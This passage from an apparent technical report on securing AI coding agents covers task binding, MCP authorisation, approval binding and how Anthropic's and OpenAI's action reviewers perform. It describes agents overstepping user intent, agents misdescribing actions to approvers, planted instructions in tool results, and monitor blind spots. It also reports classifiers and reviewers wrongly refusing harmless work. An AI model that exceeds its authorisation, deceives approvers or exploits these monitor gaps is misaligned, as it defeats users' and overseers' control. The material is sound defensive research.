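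In the upload example, an operator who relied on complaints could choose the worse rule. Suppose users complain about every false refusal but notice only one in ten missed violations. Allowing all the uploads produces 50 errors and about five complaints. Allowing only uploads to sites that the user named produces 15 errors but ten or eleven complaints.

Still, Bhatia and Neuman draw the line between rules and intent too sharply. The scheduling assistant's rule is explicit, yet nobody can confirm from a single run that the assistant followed it. And people can often report what they wanted. Before the outcome is known, an operator could ask users about a random sample of actions, including ones that nobody complained about. The answers would contain mistakes, but they wouldn't depend on users noticing a problem. Asking too often would make the answers less reliable, because people who see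 frequent prompts start to approve them without reading.

Bhatia and Neuman's argument is strongest when the user had no definite intention. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may not have thought about remote branches at all, so any answer they gave later would be a new decision, not evidence of an earlier one. Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report a clear pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's intent. This is sensible even if measuring intent is difficult rather than impossible.

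The same paper describes a case where a refusal follows the rules but may still be wrong for the user. An agent pays a holding deposit on a rental flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly blocks the transfer of this data and ends the process, so the application is never completed and the user loses the deposit. The user might have preferred to negotiate, or to hand over the documents and get the flat. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the system explain the trade-off and let the user choose before it aborts, although they concede that the user may be asleep or offline when the choice comes up.

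## How does an external layer know whose task an action belongs to?

Before an external layer can compare an action with the user's request, it has to identify which request the agent is working on. Suppose a developer is running two agents, one working on "clean up old branches" and the other fixing a login page. A gateway receives a call to delete a remote branch. The developer might have wanted this if the call came from the first agent, but it is almost certainly a mistake or an attack if it came from the second. Both agents act for the same person with the same permissions, so the call may look the same to the gateway either way.

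Session binding has to keep the action linked to the request through several steps, and the link can break at any of them.

| Step | What links the action to its origin | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| The developer signs in and states a task | The application has the developer's identity and exact words | The application passes on the identity but not the words |
| The application starts the agent | The agent receives the task and a credential | Both agents receive the same credential |
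| The agent connects to the gateway | The gateway checks the credential | A connection opened for one task carries calls for the other |
| The gateway receives a call | The call contains a tool name and arguments | Nothing in the call identifies the task or an earlier approval |
| A tool server contacts the repository host | The host checks the credential on the request | The credential belongs to a service account that many users share |
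| The task ends | The application may record that it has ended | The permission stays valid and another task uses it |

When users share a service account, the host's log records everyone's deletions under that account, so an external layer can't tell which user a deletion belongs to. If only one user's tasks share a credential or connection, the layer can identify the user but not the task.

*Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance* (2026), an internet draft (a proposal for a technical standard), defines channels, application sessions and task bindings separately. A channel is one secure connection, an application session can span several channels, and a task binding covers a single task, invocation or delegated operation. A gateway that has checked only the channel has identified the program at the other end, but not the task that program is working on.

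### What the Model Context Protocol carries

The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server asks for the user's consent and issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. The Agentic AI Foundation sums up the authorisation server's job as answering "who is this and what were they granted". The tool server then checks that the token is meant for that tool server, and that the token's permissions and the tool server's own policy allow the request.

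Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), all of this is optional, and tool servers that communicate with the agent as local programs should take credentials from their environment instead. If a remote server uses the rules, every request must carry a token issued for that server. The token's permissions, called scopes, describe kinds of operation, such as `files:write`. A gateway can establish from such a token that the developer let this application change files, but not that the developer asked for this change.

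Scopes also accumulate. If a token lacks a permission, the server's refusal lists the missing scope, and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one, which avoids repeated interruptions. But if the application uses one token for both of the developer's tasks, the login task can also use a permission that was added for the branch task.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server from passing the client's token to the next service and requires a separate token for that service. This prevents anyone from using a token at a service it wasn't issued for, but the separate token may or may not identify the original user.

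A user's approval of one program can end up covering another. Some tool servers act as proxies and present a single identity to an outside service on behalf of all their clients. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may skip the consent page when a different client requests access. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires these proxies to get the user's consent for each client separately.

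### Why MCP dropped sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP server could issue a session ID at the start of a session, and the client sent it with every later request. The current version of MCP removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A gateway that used the session ID to group an agent's calls now needs another way to group them.

But the session number never reliably identified the task. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, found that applications defined sessions differently. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications started one at launch, and web applications typically started one per page load. No convention determined whether a subagent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work) shared its parent's session.

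A single session also couldn't fit every kind of shared state. Alexander describes several subagents that research products for one order. They need a common shopping basket, but each needs its own browser. Under the new approach, the server creates a basket and returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. The main agent can give every subagent the same basket handle, while each subagent creates its own browser.

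Handles end up in chat logs and in subagents' prompts, so a server can't treat possession of one as proof of permission. The Model Context Protocol recommends storing each handle with the verified user's identity and rejecting it if anyone else presents it. That protects users from each other but doesn't separate one user's tasks. If the login agent came across a handle from the branch task, the handle would pass this check because both tasks belong to the same user.

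The new version of the Model Context Protocol has two features that help to trace a call's origin. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool server may now question the user only while it is handling a request, so every question follows from something that the user "(or their agent)" started. The rule doesn't establish which of them started it. The protocol also standardises the names of optional tracing labels, which can follow a call from the application through the tool server to the services behind it. An investigator could use these labels to connect the logs, but a label isn't a credential and gives no permission.

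### Tokens for delegation and single transactions

Several other mechanisms carry more context than an ordinary access token. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) discusses OAuth token exchange, which can record a chain of parties acting for one another. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) asks the user to approve a request on a separate device. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) surveys newer proposals, including invocation-bound capability tokens (Prakash) and PAuth (Sharma and colleagues).

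| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Which program is acting for which user, through which intermediaries | Whether authority shrank at each step, and what the agent has already done |
| CIBA with detailed requests | That the user approved a described request | Whether the description was accurate, since the requesting system writes it and the user doesn't sign it |
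| Invocation-bound capability tokens | Who passed authority to whom, and how each party narrowed it | Whether combining permitted data reveals something the user may not see |
| PAuth | Which calls each service should expect for a task, and where their arguments came from | Whether the expected calls match what the user meant |

The first three can prove identity, delegation or consent, but not purpose. A valid delegation chain from the developer to the main agent to a subagent would look the same whether the subagent was deleting the branches the developer meant or others in the same repository. PAuth comes closest to proving purpose because it derives the expected calls from the task description. According to Tallam, PAuth completed every harmless task in its tests and raised a warning on every injected attack.

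A grant can also outlast the reason for it. Tallam notes that a system can check authority when the workflow starts, at each access, or before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start is simple but misses later changes, while checking at each access catches them but may stop the work halfway.

Short-lived tokens limit this problem less for agents than for people, because agents act faster. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised operations after authorisation is withdrawn grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a token valid for another five minutes could make 3,000 calls. If the token instead expires after a set number of operations, the limit is the same at any speed. But somebody still has to tell the layer that the task has ended, or another task can use the remaining calls.

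### Grants that only narrow

Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, is meant to stop authority from growing as agents delegate. When a session starts, trusted infrastructure creates a signed record of what the session may do. Each scope *S* has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and prohibited combinations of actions *X*. At each delegation, the infrastructure combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

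S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition from either scope applies. Suppose the main agent may read, write and delete in the repositories `web` and `billing`. It delegates to a subagent whose role allows reading, deleting and sending external messages in `web` and `docs`. The subagent may only read and delete, and only in `web`. DelegateGuard's grants shrink in a similar way.

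The record also includes budgets. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and the session has a ceiling on the total. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the session has used 0.5, a subagent can reach only resources that score 0.3 or less. Muruaga proves that a subagent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, because the subagent inherits the amount already used and can't have a higher ceiling. It may still be able to reach just as much, so delegation reduces the possible damage only if somebody has defined narrower roles or budgets.

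Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test imitated a fully compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attacks that sent data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the defence, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The defence also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions and by 13.9 points otherwise.

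Eighteen of the 609 attacks of all kinds got through. Fourteen of the 18 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded. In the branch example, permission to delete in `web` would cover every branch there.

The list of prohibited combinations has to be complete too. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, the success rate of data theft on that second benchmark rose from zero to 39.9%. Even a complete list applies only within a session. If an agent reads a confidential file in one session and sends it in another, the design permits both actions, so the guarantee depends on assigning each call to the right session. MCP no longer provides a session number, so the gateway or the application has to make that assignment.

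### A failed binding that looked successful

Tallam reports a case from a business AI platform where the link broke without any attacker. Entering a shared workspace was supposed to bind the user's session to it, so that later actions would stay within that workspace's permissions. Sometimes the binding failed, but the service still returned HTTP 200, the standard success code. The user then worked without the workspace's restrictions while believing they were active, and the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken place.

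In a related fault on the same platform, a gateway that couldn't bind a session to a workspace fell back to the user's general permissions. This widened the user's access without anyone being notified, though falling back can be sensible when a convenience feature fails, because the user can keep working. The engineers fixed both faults by making a request fail if its binding fails.

These are the developer's own accounts of one platform, and they involve people entering workspaces, not agents delegating to each other. They don't show how common such faults are. But an external layer would be vulnerable to the same fault if it applied the user's full permissions whenever the task was missing. The fault would be hard to notice because legitimate work would continue normally.

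### Why a subagent's task looks authorised

Delegation can mislead a monitor even when every credential is correct. Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier compares actions with the user's messages. When the main agent delegates to a subagent, its instructions appear where the user's message would normally be. If the developer wrote "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete five named remote branches, the classifier compares the subagent's deletions with an explicit order to delete those five branches.

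Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the work. The developer's own words are still available then, so the classifier can recognise the deletion as the agent's choice and deny the delegation. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because something the subagent read might have hijacked it. This second check reviews all of the subagent's actions but can only attach a warning to the results. It can't undo a deletion, so preventing one depends on the first check and on the classifier's review of each action the subagent takes.

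The hand-off check relies on a model's judgement of what the user authorised. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not have agreed to overwrite the branch's history. A system could also send the user's original message to the subagent's monitor, labelled separately from the main agent's instructions. The monitor would still have to interpret the message, but it wouldn't mistake the agent's words for the user's.

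### Binding an approval to an action

Asking the user directly avoids some of this interpretation, but only if the answer applies to the action that runs. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. European payment rules already apply a version of the second condition by making a payment code valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

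Many agent frameworks don't bind an approval to the exact action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and could measure this binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four failed, which means that something could change the action after the approval. In their reading, none of the ten frameworks produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. In Khan's earlier tests, by contrast, the problem was that actions ran before the person decided.

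Their own gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), uses a technique called effect binding:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway converts the call to a standard description that includes the tool, every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the description changes.
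3. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user's phone displays the action and, if the user agrees, signs a message containing the hash and a one-time value.
5. When the agent retries with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored action. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway refuses.

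In scripted tests, the researchers tried changing the arguments after approval, reusing an approval, extending one to a new recipient, and redirecting a file name. All four worked every time against an approval that covered only the session or run, and none worked against ASU. This is expected, since the gateway ignores any changes the agent makes to its own copy of the action. The gateway's own processing takes a few milliseconds.

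Kodathala and colleagues also proved the binding properties with Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. They assumed that the user decides from the gateway's description and not the agent's explanation, and that only the user may register the phone's signing key. They also assumed that the web page on the phone displays the same action that it submits for signing, because the phone's signing component doesn't display the action itself.

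### Showing the approver the real action

Binding doesn't help if the approver misunderstands what they are approving. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to another address and describes the email without mentioning the copy. ASU builds the approval card from the stored action, lists both recipients in the title, and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models, and all of them approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card.

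The broader tests used simulated approvers and language models, so they provide no evidence about how well people judge such prompts.

| Approver | Attacks approved from the agent's description | Attacks approved from the trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Simulated, believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the explanation |
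| 15 language models, on a separate set of attacks | 70% | 2% |

The first two rows show how many attacks succeeded in AgentDojo tasks where the agent lied about its action. The simulated approver in the first row is better than any person at spotting differences, so 3% is a best case. That 3% consists entirely of actions that the policy allowed without requiring approval.

The card also led the language models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they refused none when they worked from the agent's description. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text that stood in for real messages, and the rate would have been about 2% without the refusals that cited it. In practice, a card may well cause some extra refusals, because it gives the approver more details to object to.

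Using a phone instead of showing the same card on the agent's machine made no measurable difference. The tests never included an attacker who controlled that machine's display, the case where a separate device should help most. The phone's signature also lets an outsider verify the approval later.

MCP's feature for asking the user a question doesn't tie the answer to a specific action. In one test, a tool server requested approval for two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000. The user would have seen the same question for both, and both payments went through after a yes. MCP's documentation already directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which the test didn't cover.

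ASU also lets a user grant a standing permission, which approves similar actions in advance. The recipient, account and file path must stay the same, while the amount can vary up to a limit. This means fewer prompts, but it makes a careless approval more harmful. In one test, an agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, and a simulated approver sometimes approved without reading. The approver let through 30% of attacks when each action needed its own approval and 70% when standing permissions were available.

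### A token for one deletion

In the branch example, suppose the agent proposes deleting two remote branches, `old-menu` and `login-test`. The developer sees both names on a trusted card and approves, and the gateway signs a token for the deletion. ASU can issue similar tokens that contain a hash of the action, the intended service, an expiry time and a single-use number. ASU's description of the action includes the user and session, and this example adds a task number.

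| Field | Value | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer, as verified at sign-in | Another user's agent uses the token |
| Task | The number that the application gave to the clean-up request | The login agent uses the token |
| Action | Delete remote branches | The agent overwrites the branches instead |
| Arguments | The repository, `old-menu` and `login-test` | The agent adds a third branch after the approval |
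| Service | The service that carries out the deletion | A different service accepts the token |
| Expiry | Five minutes after the approval | The agent uses the token the next day |
| Single-use number | A random value | The deletion runs twice |

The service compares these fields with the request and rejects it if they don't match. The application has to assign the task number, because an agent that chose its own could label any action as part of any task. The two agents also need separate credentials so that the service can identify which one is presenting the token.

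The token doesn't prove that the deletion is a good idea. The developer may have approved `login-test` without realising that a colleague was still using it. Or the agent may have proposed that branch because of an instruction in a planted file. In both cases, the card would show the correct branch name but not how the branch got onto the list. Showing that would require a record of where each argument came from.

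The branch could also change after the approval. If a colleague adds new work to `old-menu` two minutes later, the name still matches, so the service deletes the new work too. System-call checkers had the same problem when a file name came to refer to something else between the check and the action. The gateway could prevent such deletions by including the identifier of each branch's latest version in the token and having the service refuse to delete a branch if its identifier has changed.

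Finally, the token constrains the agent only if the repository host accepts no other credential. If the developer's ordinary credential still works and the agent can find it, the agent can delete any branch without the token.

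## What should a reviewer of the agent's actions be shown?

A token can tie a deletion to the right user and task, but a reviewer still needs context to judge whether the deletion is what the user asked for. The agent wrote much of the text that would explain its action, and strangers may have written some of the rest, in the files and web pages that the agent read. Without any of this text, the reviewer may not understand the action, but reading all of it may lead them to accept the agent's mistaken reasons or follow the same planted instruction that misled the agent.

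Suppose an agent proposes to delete remote branches after the request to "clean up old branches". A reviewer could receive any of the following.

| Material | Who wrote it | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | The user | That the user wanted a clean-up | The request is vague |
| Tool calls | The agent | The exact delete command | A pattern or script may do more than its text suggests |
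| The agent's messages | The agent | That the agent believes nobody uses the branches | The agent may be wrong and sound certain |
| Tool results | Programs, colleagues and strangers | Which branches exist and when they last changed | They may contain planted instructions |
| The agent's reasoning | The agent | Why it took "old branches" to include remote ones | It may leave out what actually drove the choice |
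| Independent checks | A program outside the agent's control | Whether the branches contain unmerged work | They answer only the questions a developer thought of |

Anthropic and OpenAI both use models to review their coding agents' actions, and they made different choices from this list.

### How auto mode handles an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions that used to interrupt the user. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

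Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows commands that match the user's narrow rules and tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the creation of subagents. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because such rules would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

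The classifier works in two stages. First, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking outputs a single yes-or-no token. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same transcript and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the quick first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

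Two rules in Anthropic's prompt for the classifier concern context. The first is to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's text, which is in an earlier tool call. The second is to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

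The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out what the agent wrote to the user because an agent can produce persuasive but false justifications, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved something earlier. It strips out tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's secrets to an outside web address, the classifier never reads the file. It doesn't need to, because sending secrets there goes against the user's request whatever prompted it.

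Without the output of the agent's commands, the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. In the branch example, it would receive the command that listed the branches but not the list, so it couldn't check whose branches matched the pattern.

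Anthropic also tested the classifier with other parts of the transcript, using a set of real actions where the agent had overstepped. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the classifier through its framing. When shown only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for because it wasn't given their requests.

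This result is useful because few companies have tested the question on real incidents, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison. It describes a set of only 52 overeager actions, so two or three of them could have changed the ranking. The comparison also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so it doesn't show which of them made performance worse.

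### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

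If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the quick check would have stopped about 850 of them, and written reasoning would have reduced that to about 40. But the same leniency also let more leaks through, 57 instead of 18.

The 17% figure matters most because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. The classifier missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30% (using Wilson's method). The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on this set, which makes the 6.6% look better than it would on new cases.

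Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from the classifier overestimating how far the user's consent reached, the problem described earlier. It might treat the user's approval of one action as standing permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A longer transcript wouldn't obviously help, because the classifier already had the user's words but not the limit the user had in mind, which people often don't state.

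*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests for server and deployment work in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. The study evaluated 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 37% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives.

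But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its decisions carried no useful information on these cases. Ji and colleagues built the test to be ambiguous and ran it in spring 2026, before Anthropic changed what the classifier receives, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use. It does suggest that when a request leaves the scope open, a capable model reading the request does little better than guessing.

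### Facts that the agent did not supply

In August 2026, Anthropic said that the classifier now receives the repository's current git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`, which shows what the command would destroy. Before a push or a pull request, auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for a team's private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

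These changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about its environment. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

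The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the held-out attacks also started at 12%, the changes would have left about 8% of them undetected, which is still an improvement. The evidence for environmental facts is weaker, because Anthropic added explicit rules about sensitive data at the same time and doesn't report how much each change contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report the new version's false refusal rate.

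Still, this classifier had done worse when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results, and it seems to have done better when it was shown repository visibility and git status. The difference is probably who controls the content. An agent can write "this repository is private" when it isn't, but the agent's beliefs don't affect the hosting service's answer. An answer limited to "public", "private" or "trusted" also can't contain an argument or a planted instruction.

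Some sources are more independent of the agent than others, though. Git status describes files the agent has been editing, so the agent has some influence over it, much as a hostile guest could influence what a hypervisor reads from the guest's memory. The hosting service's record of who can view a repository is harder for the agent to change.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much independently gathered facts help a reviewer. They start with the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a project. In one project it deletes only the build files, but in another, whose Makefile defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its history. The request and the command are the same in both projects, so a reviewer who sees only those can't tell which case is harmful.

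The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what it does. A reviewing model then receives a report, typically under a kilobyte, that lists changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the reviewer blocks the command, the sandbox returns to its earlier state. Its developers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

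| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects instead of a prediction | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects, without the dialogue | 1.0% | 0% |

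With no reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Showing the reviewer the dialogue made it more suspicious of everything but no better at distinguishing dangerous commands from their safe twins. Showing it a prediction had the same effect and left it unsure whenever it couldn't rule out harm, so it blocked every safe twin whose tool was an unreadable compiled program. Only the observed effects reduced both missed dangers and wrongly blocked safe tasks, because only they differed reliably between a task and its twin.

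A reviewer with good evidence still needs the user's request, although the bottom row might suggest otherwise. That row reflects how the researchers built the tasks. The hidden harm never touched a file that the user had named, and no safe twin damaged a file worth keeping, so a reviewer could do well by objecting whenever such a file was damaged. If the user had asked the agent to delete source files, the observed effects would have looked alarming, and only the request would have shown that the user wanted the files deleted.

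Wu and colleagues also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, where the harm was often easier to spot in the command, the share fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the figures compare two ways of informing a reviewer and don't measure the classifier that Anthropic ships.

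Facts help a reviewer only if it can interpret them. With a weaker model as the reviewer, adding the observed effects cut false refusals from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report also includes excerpts from changed files, which a stranger may have written, so Caper instructs the reviewer to treat the whole report as evidence and never as instructions. The tests did not include attacks tailored to the system.

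### Do people review better?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a study environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

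The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In this study, the testers and the classifier hardly made up for each other's mistakes. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate. Requiring both to approve a command would have caught 943 instead of 937.

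The study measures whether people notice a command they have no reason to expect, not how well they judge one they have read. Someone who knows what "old branches" means in their own project has context that no classifier receives, but these testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs. They also had nothing to lose, since a mistake couldn't damage their own files. The company that sells the classifier commissioned the study. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%, and the company's account doesn't compare how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless ones.

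How closely people review an agent's actions depends on what they are shown. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections must reflect ordinary disagreement about how to do the work rather than concerns about safety. But a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and it comes once, while permission prompts can number in the hundreds.

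Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The comparison is weakened because users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's customer report, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand whenever a session touches production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more harm to production systems even if reviewers are careful.

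An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual review before the agent posts comments on a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode to never approve messages to other people. Both users seem to know which decisions depend on information the classifier can't get, such as how a colleague would take a message.

### What OpenAI shows its reviewer

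By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a permitted folder and run local commands without review. It has to request approval to go beyond these limits, for example to use the network or edit files elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how a separate reviewing agent can answer these requests in place of the user.

The reviewer gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

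OpenAI includes the two things that Anthropic removes, so auto-review can trace job abc123 to the query that produced it, which auto mode can't do. But this means the reviewer reads text that an attacker may have written, along with the agent's own account of what it is doing. Nobody appears to have published a test of both approaches on the same actions with the same model. Claude Code did better than Codex in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but the agents' own models also differed, so the result doesn't show which approach is better.

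*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the company's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

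On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to deny. The reviewer's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions looks better than the 17% that Anthropic's classifier missed on real ones, but invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones, and the two companies may define "overeager" differently.

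A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then receives the override as context but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action. This limits what one approval can permit, because Codex records the approval's scope instead of leaving a model to infer it.

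Trębacz and colleagues found cases in testing where the reviewer approved commands it shouldn't have, and they don't expect such a system to ever give firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Which model reviews, and when

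AI control starts from a concern about hidden intentions. Researchers in this field study how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if training has failed to give them the right goals. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which treats the company's own agents as possible insider threats, like employees who already have access to the building.

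In DeepMind's plan, the timing of a review depends on the potential harm. If the harm would be small and reversible, a monitor can read the transcript afterwards and people can repair the damage. If it would be severe, the monitor has to block the action before it happens. A later review has more context because it covers what the agent did next and what resulted, but it comes too late to stop an email from being sent. A blocking monitor has to decide using only the record so far, and its review delays the work.

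Shah and Flynn report that DeepMind has run a prototype of the delayed kind on a million coding tasks. Most of what it flagged came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to reach the user's goal, not from hostile intent. Anthropic designed its classifier to catch the same kinds of errors. For current use, then, a reviewer mostly needs to know what the user wanted.

Developers also have to choose which model reviews the agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate model call even if the reviewer is as capable as the agent, because training pushes the agent to finish its task, and an approval step is an obstacle to that. DeepMind's options include a less sophisticated model that the company trusts, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). A weaker model may be less able to scheme with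 the agent, but it is also a worse judge. OpenAI's researchers found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and working out what users intended, and Caper's weaker reviewer did badly even with good evidence. A typical arrangement today is for one frontier agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But if both are the same model, they may misread "old branches" in the same way.

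### Should a monitor read the agent's reasoning?

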